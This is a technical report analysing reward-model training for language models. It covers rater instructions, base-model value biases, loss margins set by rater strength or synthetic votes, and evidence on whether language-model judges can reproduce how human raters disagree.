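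The instructions developers give raters can matter more than who the raters are. In the jailbreak experiment described earlier, a reward model trained on labels for helpfulness preferred the harmful response far more often than one trained on labels for harmlessness. But those two criteria conflicted, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary change in instructions would matter, such as telling raters to prefer short answers or to penalise political statements. To measure that, a developer could randomly split one workforce in half, give both halves the same pairs of responses but different instructions, and train a reward model on each half's labels.

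Rating instructions also make it harder to infer raters' opinions from a reward model's scores. A rater who supports a policy may still mark down a response that endorses it because the guidelines call for neutrality. The label then reflects the developer's rule rather than the opinion the rater would give in a survey.

### The same preference data on different base models

A reward model's scores depend partly on its base model, the language model it is built from, even when the preference data stay the same. The most direct evidence comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, in which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing instead.

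They then compared how the models ranked words from two categories that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized. On average, the ten top-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

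These ten models also differed in training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama and a small Gemma. They used the same preference pairs and settings for both and saved copies during training. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and it took around 100,000 pairs to largely remove it.

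Two further comparisons suggest that 100,000 preferences isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion words even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest amount of data. A pair of existing Llama and Gemma reward models also showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. But their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

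Meta and Google had already instruction-tuned the base models used in the controlled runs, so these runs alone can't show that the leanings come from pretraining. Christian and colleagues therefore also examined the versions released before that tuning. They compared the probabilities that these language models gave to the two kinds of word and found the same difference between Llama and Gemma.

A likely reason for the persistence is that preference data rarely contain a direct choice between values such as "love" and "freedom". Training changes the scores for the kinds of choices that the labels cover, and elsewhere the reward model keeps much of what it started with. If so, adding more pairs of the usual kind would correct the problem slowly, and pairs that directly compare these values might work faster.

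One-word answers are even less like chat responses than survey options are, and the experiment doesn't show which demographic groups a reward model resembles. For example, a preference for "freedom" over "love" can't be attributed to Southerners or to people with low incomes. But Christian and colleagues published their saved models, so other researchers could run a survey on them to see whether the groups whose opinions they match best change with the base model.

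Tuned language models show a similar pattern. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested all eight combinations of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training algorithms. They described situations such as a friend asking about a cake that deserved one star, and estimated from the models' answers how much weight they gave to honesty and to kindness. The base model had a more lasting influence on these weights than the feedback dataset or the algorithm, and the weights changed most in the first quarter of training.

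However, the design may understate the feedback's influence. For one of the two algorithms, Murthy and colleagues used the same ready-made reward model with both datasets. In those runs, a dataset's preference labels could affect the result only through an earlier step, in which the language model learned to imitate the chosen responses.

Better performance is another reason to switch base models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size improved reward models' performance by 3 to 14 percent. That switch may also change which values the reward model scores highly, even if the developer collects no new judgements from raters.

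## Training experiments with a margin set by synthetic judgements

Developers can also alter a reward model by changing its training loss, without collecting new human labels. Padmakumar and colleagues did this by subtracting a margin from the reward gap, so the model has to score the two responses further apart. They had a language model judge each training pair ten times and set a wide margin where the ten judgements agreed. They took the loss from Meta's Llama 2, whose developers had set the margin by how strongly a human rater preferred the chosen response.

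### Margins from raters' strength of preference

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, had raters choose between two responses and mark the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The margin m depended on the mark:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Without a margin, a reward gap of 2.2 brings the loss down to 0.11. With a margin of 3, the same loss requires a gap of 5.2, which gives the chosen response a probability of 99.5 percent.

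The team tried two scales of margin on their reward model for helpfulness and measured how often it gave the rater's choice the higher score.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scale: margin | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
| Large scale: margin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Accuracy with no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
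| Accuracy with small scale | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large scale | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Both scales raised overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. Most of the gain came from pairs with a big difference in quality, and on the closest pairs the large scale was slightly less accurate than no margin. These effects are small, and if the test set held 10,000 pairs, each overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The estimated difference between models would be more precise than that because they are tested on the same pairs.

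The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, the large scale more so than the small one. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift and recommend more work on calibration. A reward gap equal to the large scale's top margin of 3 implies a 95 percent chance that a rater prefers the chosen response, but their model agreed with raters on only 80.7 percent of the pairs with that margin.

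Meta removed the margin a year later. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Its effect may also have been reduced because the Llama 3 team trained the reward model only on pairs whose winner raters had marked "significantly better" or "better", which are one step apart on either of the old scales.

That filter drops the choices raters felt least strongly about. It can still keep contested pairs, because two raters can hold strong and opposite preferences. If one rater finds a religious condolence letter significantly better than a secular one and another rater finds it significantly worse, the pair would pass the filter whichever of them judged it.

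### Ten votes from one language model

Padmakumar and colleagues set the margin by how much a group of raters agrees, rather than by how strongly one rater feels. They write that several people would ideally judge every pair, but that relabelling existing datasets costs too much. They instead used synthetic judgements from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then the best-performing open model on a Stanford benchmark. It judged each pair in the reward model's four training datasets ten times. By Touvron and colleagues' counts, the public versions of those datasets hold about 390,000 comparisons, so judging them all ten times would take nearly four million judgements.

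If v of the ten votes go to response A, the margin is

m = |v − 5| / 5

A 10–0 vote therefore gives a margin of 1, 9–1 gives 0.8, 7–3 gives 0.4 and 5–5 gives 0. The human label still determines which response counts as chosen, and the votes affect only the margin. Padmakumar and colleagues kept the margin between 0 and 1 because of Meta's experiments with different scales.

The judging prompt called for the better answer, meaning the factually correct one for a question and a helpful, harmless one for a conversation. It included no instruction to answer as a particular person, so the ten votes can differ only because the model draws its words at random. Top-p was set to 0.9, which means the model draws each word from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

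When the choice is between two letters, this setting can turn a strong preference into a unanimous vote. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.92, the set contains only "A", so all ten votes are for "A". At a probability of 0.85, "B" stays in the set, and ten draws would include at least one vote for it about 80 percent of the time. Both calculations assume that the model gives almost no probability to anything but the two letters and that no other sampling setting changes the probabilities.

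Ten votes are also a small sample. A judge equally likely to vote either way would split them 5–5 only about a quarter of the time, and its margin would average 0.25 instead of 0. Synthetic votes may not split the way people's votes do, but the margin has some odd consequences even if they do.

### What the margin does to the reward gap

These calculations follow from the loss and are not in the paper. For a single label, how strongly training widens the reward gap g depends on the size of the loss's slope, σ(m − g), where m is the margin. When the gap is zero, this is 0.73 for a unanimous pair and 0.50 for an evenly split one.

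But the force is also 0.50 under the ordinary loss, so the margin makes no difference on contested pairs and only pushes the model harder on agreed ones. If the ten votes split 5–5 on the river and the weaver and the one human label favours the river, the loss still keeps falling as the model scores the river further above the weaver.

Now suppose there are many human labels for the pair, or for many similar pairs, and a share p of them favours A. The best gap is the one at which the labels for A and the labels for B pull equally hard:

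p · σ(m − g) = (1 − p) · σ(m + g)

The next table assumes that the synthetic votes split in the same proportion as the human labels.

| Split | Margin | Force at zero gap | Best gap without margin | Best gap with margin | Share implied with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1 | 0.73 | no limit | no limit | – |
| 9–1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 2.20 | 2.91 | 95% |
| 8–2 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 86% |
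| 7–3 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 74% |
| 6–4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 5–5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

When the loss has no margin, the reward gap that minimises it reproduces the preference share. Adding the margin makes that gap overstate every majority, so a 90 percent share comes out as 95 percent. Padmakumar and colleagues want the reward model to predict the share, so the margin works against their aim. They call it a form of regularisation, but regularisation usually restrains a model, and this margin makes the model more confident.

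The formula also ignores which option the votes favour, so a label that every synthetic judgement rejects gets the same boost as one that they all support. Suppose the human rater chose the river and all ten synthetic judgements favour the weaver. The margin is again 1, so the loss pushes the river's score up with a force of 0.73 instead of 0.50.

Padmakumar and colleagues don't report how often the votes conflicted with the labels, but such conflicts were probably not rare. When Touvron and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers, it agreed with Meta's raters on 58.6 percent of the helpfulness pairs. We can't infer a rate for Llama-3-70B-Instruct from this figure, because the judge and the data were different and many of the pairs were close.

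Giving the margin a sign would solve this problem. If it were (votes for the chosen response − 5) / 5, a label that all ten votes contradict would have a margin of −1, and the force at zero gap would fall to 0.27. The exaggeration would remain, because the best gap for the 9–1 pair would be 2.20 + 0.80 = 3.00, which again implies 95 percent.

The original margin could still help with contested pairs. A reward model uses one set of weights for all its training data, so giving some pairs more influence on those weights leaves the others with relatively less. At zero gap, a unanimous pair has about 1.5 times as much influence as an evenly split one, and the ratio approaches 2.7 as the gap grows. If the labels on contested pairs are close to random, the model may learn less from that randomness. Only an experiment can show how much this matters in a real model.

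### Results on the 150 pairs

Padmakumar and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-V3 with the new loss on the original reward model's training data. They then tested it on the same 150 pairs, against the same estimates of the preference share.

| Pairs | Correlation: original model | Correlation: with margin | L1 error: original model | L1 error: with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-answer prompts | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.263 | 0.234 |
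| Single-answer prompts | 0.802 | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
| Out-of-domain, multiple-answer | 0.251 | 0.384 | 0.281 | 0.244 |
| Distinguishable responses | 0.640 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.219 |
| Indistinguishable responses | 0.631 | 0.652 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| WebGPT | 0.677 | 0.637 | 0.171 | 0.159 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| OpenAI summaries | 0.468 | 0.585 | 0.274 | 0.207 |
| InstructGPT-J | 0.573 | 0.544 | 0.315 | 0.319 |
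| PRISM | 0.472 | 0.658 | 0.275 | 0.205 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.255 | 0.270 |

As expected from the method's design, results on multiple-answer prompts improved on both measures, while results on single-answer prompts hardly changed. The improvement was larger out-of-domain.

The net improvement came entirely from two of the six datasets, which supply 50 of the 150 pairs. L1 error fell by about 0.07 on both PRISM and the summaries, while small gains and losses on the other four datasets cancelled out. A method for handling disagreement ought to help on PRISM, which has many value-laden and controversial conversations. But UltraFeedback is out-of-domain, like PRISM, and its error rose.

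Chance could explain a good part of this. Padmakumar and colleagues report no significance test in the main text or the appendix. Both models were tested on the same pairs, so the proper test needs the correlation between their predictions. The paper doesn't give that correlation, so outsiders can't run the test. The next table shows the p-values for two plausible correlations. It uses 40 pairs for the out-of-domain group because the paper's figure of 34 is probably a mistake.

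| Change in correlation | p-value if the models' predictions correlate at 0.9 | p-value if they correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-answer, 0.572 to 0.626 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Out-of-domain multiple-answer, 0.251 to 0.384 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PRISM, 0.472 to 0.658 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

PRISM has the largest change among six datasets, so its p-value should meet a stricter standard than 0.05. The improvement on multiple-answer prompts would be significant at the usual level only if the two models' predictions correlated above about 0.94.

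### The missing control

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem than sample size. Padmakumar and colleagues used the ready-made original model as the baseline but trained the new one themselves, trying a range of learning rates and keeping the version that did best on validation data. The two models therefore differ in more than the margin. A fair control would be a third model trained the same way with every margin set to zero, but the paper doesn't include one.

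The direction of the L1 result makes this omission more serious. The error on multiple-answer prompts fell by 0.029, though we might have expected it to rise, because the margin pushes rewards further apart and the original model already appeared overconfident on those prompts. The margin may have corrected some predictions that had favoured the wrong response, which would reduce the error even if the model became more confident overall. Another possible explanation is that the new training run used a lower learning rate, which produced smaller reward gaps and less extreme probabilities with or without a margin. A histogram of the two models' reward gaps would help distinguish between these explanations.

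Padmakumar and colleagues also didn't compare the margin with training on the same ten votes as a soft label, which is the most direct way to use them. Nor did they train a language model on the new rewards, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with the margin would give more varied answers or please more of its users. If anything, the calculated gaps suggest less variety. At β = 1, and assuming that the frozen copy produces both responses equally often, the optimum for a pair with a 90 percent share would move from giving the favoured response 90 percent of the time to about 95 percent.

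Padmakumar and colleagues describe the method as a stopgap for developers who can't afford to collect preferences again. They warn that synthetic judgements may misrepresent groups of users in ways that are hard to detect.

### Later margins that adapt to each pair

Most later work has tried to set margins without human ratings of preference strength. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposed basing them on the reward model's own confidence. Three papers from 2025 use different sources for the margin.

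In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) compute the margin from how similar the two responses are and how far apart the reward model currently scores them. In *ChARM*, which is about chatbots that play fictional characters, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities that the model gives to the text of the two responses. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ask a judge which of two preferences is stronger.

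| | Margin is widest when | Test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | the responses are similar and the model can't yet separate them | Reward-model benchmarks, in-domain and out-of-domain | Better than several existing methods |
| Fang and colleagues | the model finds the chosen response much likelier than the rejected one | Agreement with human labels on role-play | 56.5% to 68.6% for staying true to the character's background; 55.1% to 66.4% for the character's appeal |
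| Chittepu and colleagues | the preference is stronger than another one with a wide gap | Win rate against a model trained without margins | 62.2%, against 56.9% for margins taken from scores |

Li and colleagues give similar responses wide margins, which is the opposite of what Padmakumar and colleagues intended. In their method, each combination of a chosen and a rejected response in a training batch has a cost:

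cost = γ · similarity + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(reward gap))

where γ sets the balance between the two parts. An algorithm called optimal transport then matches chosen with rejected responses across the batch at a low total cost, and each pair's margin is a weighted sum of its costs. With γ at 0.5, two near-identical sentences with a similarity of 0.95 and no reward gap would have a cost of 0.73. Two responses with a similarity of 0.6 and a gap of 3 would have a cost of 0.32.

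This makes sense if the label is right and the model has missed a subtle difference, such as one wrong digit in a calculation. It makes much less sense for "fall" and "autumn", where the label may depend only on where the rater grew up, yet the wide margin would train the model to score the two words far apart. Similarity alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Fang and colleagues move in the other direction. Their margin is

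m = (language-modelling loss on the rejected response) − (language-modelling loss on the chosen response)

The language-modelling loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a response. If the log probabilities are −40 for the chosen response and −42 for the rejected one, the margin is 2. Swapping them makes the margin −2 and reduces the force at zero gap from 0.88 to 0.12. Unlike the ten-vote margin, this one can be negative, so the model learns less from a label that favours the response it considers less probable. This risks weakening the influence of raters with unusual tastes, because the model may assign low probability to the responses they prefer. In the published formula, longer responses also tend to have larger losses, so the margin grows when the rejected response is the longer one.

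Fang and colleagues' gains of 11 to 12 points are far too large to be chance, but they don't come from the margin alone. They also added a term to the loss that trained the reward model to keep writing in character. Without that term, the margin raised agreement to 65.0 and 61.5 percent, which is 8.5 and 6.4 points above the ordinary loss. They don't report a model with the extra term but no margin. The ordinary reward model was also hardly better than guessing on characters it hadn't seen in training, where it agreed with human labels 50.8 and 52.0 percent of the time.

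They also trained language models with the resulting rewards, which Padmakumar and colleagues had not done. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.58 with rewards from the margin-trained reward model and 3.26 with rewards from the ordinary one. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 3.73 and 3.51, respectively.

Li and colleagues thus tend to give a wide margin to a pair that the model can't separate, while Fang and colleagues tend to give it a narrow one. Both teams report better reward models. Their data and base models differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a margin can help a reward model pick the preferred response without tracking how much people disagree. Neither team compared its reward model's probabilities with the shares of raters who preferred each response, so the gains provide little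 evidence about whether the models became better at representing divided opinion.

### Comparing one preference with another

The method of Chittepu and colleagues comes closest to measuring how strong a preference is. Suppose a judge decides that the preference for Paris over London is stronger than the preference for a river metaphor over a weaver metaphor, and the model currently scores the river 0.4 higher than the weaver. Training then uses 0.4 as the margin for the cities. It holds this number fixed because the model could otherwise reduce the loss by scoring the weaver above the river.

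The team tested this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each response an implicit reward, β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and the margin applies to the gap between the two responses' rewards.

In the more realistic of their two experiments, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences, and the team trained a small Llama model on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Its accuracy was almost the same as plain DPO's, at 62.98 percent compared with 62.84. Its written responses improved more. UltraRM, the judge, preferred them to plain DPO's in 62.2 percent of cases, compared with 56.9 percent for a model whose margins came from UltraFeedback's scores. But UltraRM was also trained on UltraFeedback data, and it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69 percent of a sample of prompts, so its preferences may not match people's.

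In the other experiment, Chittepu and colleagues derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores and found a conflict between accuracy and response quality. When they compared every preference with two weaker ones, accuracy rose from 71.2 to 80.0 percent. Random comparisons left accuracy at 71.1 percent but produced better responses, with a win rate of 62.4 percent against 57.8. The more accurate model had improved on close pairs but got worse on clear ones. The researchers suspect that it had fitted noise in the weak preferences, which would mean that higher accuracy on contested pairs can be a bad sign.

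They also measured whether the size of the implicit reward gap correlated with the difference in UltraFeedback's scores. With random comparisons, the correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.36 in the score-based experiment and from 0.12 to 0.14 in the GPT-4.1-mini experiment. All four correlations are weak. Because the scores come from language models, the correlations don't measure how well the gaps follow human preferences.

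### Weights instead of margins

Some developers multiply the loss by preference strength instead of subtracting it from the gap. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) calls such a multiplier a margin, which can be confusing. That paper took its values from INF-ORM, a reward model whose developers had GPT-4o judge how much better each chosen response was and assigned 10, 3 or 1. *AdaJudge* (2026) also uses weights but takes the square root of preference strength, which stops the strongest preferences from dominating.

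The difference matters for preference shares. If every label on a pair has the same weight w, the weight multiplies the pull from both sides:

w · p · σ(−g) = w · (1 − p) · σ(g)

The weight cancels, so the best gap is the one that matches p, as in the ordinary loss. A weight changes how much a pair counts in training, but doesn't train the model to exaggerate the majority. Padmakumar and colleagues didn't try using their agreement measure as a weight, which would have dropped pairs with a 5–5 vote from training and counted unanimous pairs in full. If the weights come from individual raters and one side feels more strongly than the other, the weights no longer cancel, and the gap shifts towards the side with the stronger feelings.

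Chittepu and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same UltraFeedback scores and 5,000 pairs. The weighted version was more accurate at picking the preferred response, at 64.0 percent against 61.3 for the margin. But it won only 50.7 percent of comparisons with plain DPO, while the margin won 56.9 percent. Developers could reasonably choose either, depending on whether they care more about accuracy or about the text that the language model writes.

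*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects to both margins and weights. The Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose between two responses, but no comparable model explains why "significantly better" should mean a margin of 1 or 3, or a weight of 3 or 10. The paper proposes ordinal regression, which assumes that a rater's answer depends on where the reward gap between two responses falls among several cut-off points. The method learns those points from the data, so a developer wouldn't have to guess them.

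The same objection applies to the ten-vote margin. The Bradley-Terry model gives no basis for assigning a margin of 0.8 to a 9–1 vote, and the calculation above shows that any margin above zero makes the best gap larger than an uneven split implies. Ordinal regression could not directly replace the margin, because it models graded answers from raters and the ten votes have no grades.

Li, Fang, Chittepu and their colleagues don't repeat the ten-vote margin, so their results can't show whether it would help a current reward model. A repeat would need at least three models with the same base, data and range of learning rates: one with no margin, one with the vote margin and one trained on the votes as soft labels. Several training runs of each would show how much the results vary by chance. The test pairs should have enough human votes to measure a preference share directly.

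## Evidence on whether language models can simulate a panel of raters

In using the ten-vote margin, Padmakumar and colleagues assume that ten answers from one language model divide roughly as ten people's votes would. They chose their sampling setting "to mimic the variability of a group of annotators", but report no comparison between the model's votes and human votes on the same pairs. They acknowledge that earlier research gives only mixed support for this assumption.

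### What repeated votes measure

If ten randomly chosen people judge the river and weaver metaphors, the fraction who pick the river estimates the preference share. Asking one model ten times instead estimates q, the probability that this model answers "river" to this prompt. Asking it more times makes the estimate of q more precise but doesn't change how far q is from the preference share.

Even for an ideal judge, the split in a model's votes can differ from the split among people. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a river metaphor to an alternative, and the model has learned this. When asked which metaphor is better, the model can reasonably answer "river" every time, because most people would. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a 60/40 split to make the same point. A judge that picks the majority's choice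 with full confidence has no calibration error if it is right, but its confidence doesn't show that 40 percent of people disagree. Conversely, on a hard calculation, a model's votes might split even though everyone who checked the answer would agree.

A model's simulated votes may also be in the wrong proportions even when the prompt states the right ones. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "heads" were far from the stated ones. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the probability as a number.

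### The sampling error of ten votes

Ten votes give a noisy margin even when they come from ten real people. The margin is zero for a 5–5 vote and 1 for a unanimous one. The binomial formula gives its average for different populations:

| Share who would choose A | Margin at exactly that share | Average margin from ten votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
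| 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The average margin is too high for close splits because the margin is the same whichever response is ahead, so a 6–4 vote and a 4–6 vote both count as 0.2 instead of cancelling out. With ten votes, an evenly split population produces a margin of 0.4 or more about a third of the time, and a 70/30 population produces a margin of 0.2 or less about as often. Ten votes are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular pair is contested.

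With 100 votes, the average margin for an even split falls to 0.08. Developers who run an open model can avoid the sampling error by reading the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. This gives q exactly but doesn't show whether q resembles the preference share, which is the larger problem.

### How judges treat contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language-model judge chooses a tie when people disagree. They gave it the judging prompt from a chatbot benchmark and counted how often it picked a winner.

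| Human judgements of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters have clear preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive about pairs where raters disagreed as about pairs where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it was less decisive when raters disagreed, but the difference disappears for pairs where raters had clear preferences on both sides. The judge called more ties where most raters had called one, so it seems to detect when two responses are about equally good, but not when people want different things.

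These figures come from single verdicts, so they don't directly show how ten votes would split. A judge could declare a winner every time and still pick different winners on different runs. But the judge had consistent leanings. When people disagreed about whether a model should have complied with a request or refused, the judge chose the complying response in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent. Among pairs of refusals, it favoured those that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77 percent wins, 12 percent losses) over other refusals, and it usually rejected those that plainly said the model couldn't comply (22 percent wins, 71 percent losses).

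Zhang and colleagues found a stronger preference for compliance in the judge used by WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. They read the 50 prompts their model had predicted to be the most divisive, and 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse. The judge preferred the complying response in all 21. If such a preference persists across repeated samples, ten votes will be nearly unanimous on the kind of pair where the margin should be narrow.

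### Asking for a percentage instead of votes

Ni and colleagues tested whether language models can predict how human labels divide. Their five datasets cover hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and preferences from HelpSteer2. They compared models from 2024 and early 2025 with 8 to 671 billion parameters. In one condition, the model estimated what percentage of raters would give a label. In the other, it named the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers counted how often it gave each answer.

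Asking the model for a percentage predicted the share of raters with lower average error than counting ten of its answers in 92.5 percent of comparisons, and in 98.3 percent on items where raters were closely divided. Counting ten answers was usually better for predicting the majority label. This suggests that the ten-vote margin may be a poor measure, because it needs to estimate how raters split and a human label already identifies the winner.

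Even the percentages predicted chatbot preferences poorly. The next table shows the HelpSteer2 results, averaged over model sizes for the three prompted methods. "Correlation" is between the predicted and observed variance of the votes, so it measures how well a model identifies the pairs people disagree about.

| Method | Correlation, 1,000 random pairs | Error, 1,000 random pairs | Error, 200 closely divided pairs |
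|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers immediately | 0.143 | 0.254 | 0.272 |
| Same model writes out its reasoning first | 0.177 | 0.250 | 0.202 |
| Model trained for long reasoning | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| Small DeBERTa-V3 trained on human vote shares | 0.020 | 0.272 | 0.109 |

The correlations understate how well models predict disagreement, because a handful of raters gives only a rough measure of how divided people are. If preference shares were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and five people judged each pair, a perfect predictor of disagreement would have a correlation of only about 0.60. The best prompted model reached 0.230, still far below that.

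On closely divided pairs, even the best prompted model did worse than a constant guess would have. Ni and colleagues selected pairs on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters, so a model that always answered "50 percent" would be off by at most 0.17, and by 0.10 on a 3–2 vote. The best prompted model was off by 0.180. The small trained model's error was much lower, but only about what the constant answer would give, and its near-zero correlation suggests that it hadn't learned which pairs are contested. Ni and colleagues take its lower error as evidence for the value of human labels. Their case is stronger for hate speech, where the trained model's correlation was 0.554 and the best prompted model's was 0.461.

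Reasoning helped or hurt depending on the model's training. Ordinary chat models usually improved when they wrote out their reasoning first. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18 percent of comparisons on closely divided items. In a sample of cases where the two kinds of model differed, the reasoning model usually made predictions as if all raters would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary model took their different backgrounds into account. Longer reasoning rarely helped the reasoning models. Adding five labelled examples to the prompt helped on some datasets but never reduced the error on HelpSteer2.

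Meister and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model that cast the ten votes. They asked it to reproduce how particular groups, such as Democrats or women, had answered survey questions or rated their interest in books. They measured error as the fraction of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the group's.

| How the model expressed the distribution | Error |
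|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.244 |
| Wrote 30 answers in a row | 0.328 |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.495 |
| Equal share for every option, without a model | 0.363 |

Drawing separate votes from a model amounts to sampling from the probabilities in the third row, which were less accurate than assuming that people divide evenly. Those probabilities were too concentrated on one or two answers, and a top-p setting of 0.9 would concentrate them further. The model's stated percentages were more accurate, with an error of 0.225 on the questions that human volunteers also attempted, compared with 0.250 for the volunteers. Padmakumar and colleagues could have asked the model their ten-people question instead of counting its votes, although the HelpSteer2 results suggest this would help only modestly when the choice is between two chatbot responses.

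### Personas

A developer can also tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person, which is called persona prompting. Most tests of personas use opinion surveys, and many find that the simulated members of a group agree with each other too much. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared simulated Americans with respondents to a long-running US election survey. On abortion, GPT-4 and a large Llama model each gave the same answer for more than 95 percent of the simulated people in 80 percent of demographic subgroups. On immigration, this happened in almost every subgroup.

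*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that models exaggerate the differences between groups rather than flatten them. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in simulated answers. The two findings are compatible. Suppose political views account for 10 units of variance among real people and everything else accounts for 90. If the model keeps the 10 units but shrinks the 90 to 5, political views will explain 10/15, or about 67 percent, of the total, even though the group averages are no further apart.

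Other evidence suggests that personas can distort the averages too. Meister and colleagues found that models answering as Democrats gave the answer "very unlikely" 13 percent of the time when asked whether they would read a given book, while real Democrats gave it 33 percent of the time. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this gap.

Simulated raters within a group vary too little partly because the model has too little information about each person. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out that the model cannot distinguish two people with the same demographic profile. Ten votes from one such persona are again ten draws from a single distribution. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated people varied more when the model also received a real person's other survey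 answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on an earlier round of a survey helped a model rank questions by how much people disagree on them, although the model still understated the disagreement. Synthetic margins could be usable despite that error, since a developer can rescale margins that are in the right order.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied a similar idea to preference pairs. They simulated five raters by giving a judge five examples of each real rater's choices, then averaged the five sets of probabilities. For GPT-4-turbo on chatbot responses, this cut the average gap between the judge's confidence and its actual rate of agreement with the human majority from 0.217 to 0.095. But when they replaced the raters' choices in the examples with random ones, the gap still fell to 0.113, so about 85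 percent of the improvement didn't require information about any rater's preferences. Averaging over different prompts seems to have made the judge less overconfident. The test measured agreement with the majority, so it doesn't show that the simulated raters disagree with each other as real ones do.

### Panels of different models

The best evidence for simulation comes from asking many models once each. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three human coders classify texts from 14 political science studies under the same written rules. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed most, two randomly drawn model labels for a text differed 7.5 percent of the time when the humans were unanimous and 25 percent of the time when they were split. The other seven studies gave almost the same figures. Repeated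 runs of a single model also gave some indication of where the humans disagreed, but the strength of that indication varied.

This is good evidence that models and people find the same texts ambiguous. It may not extend to taste, because the coders were applying rules, not saying what they liked. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one study's rules more clearly, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. Clearer instructions would not make people agree on a matter of taste, such as which season is best.

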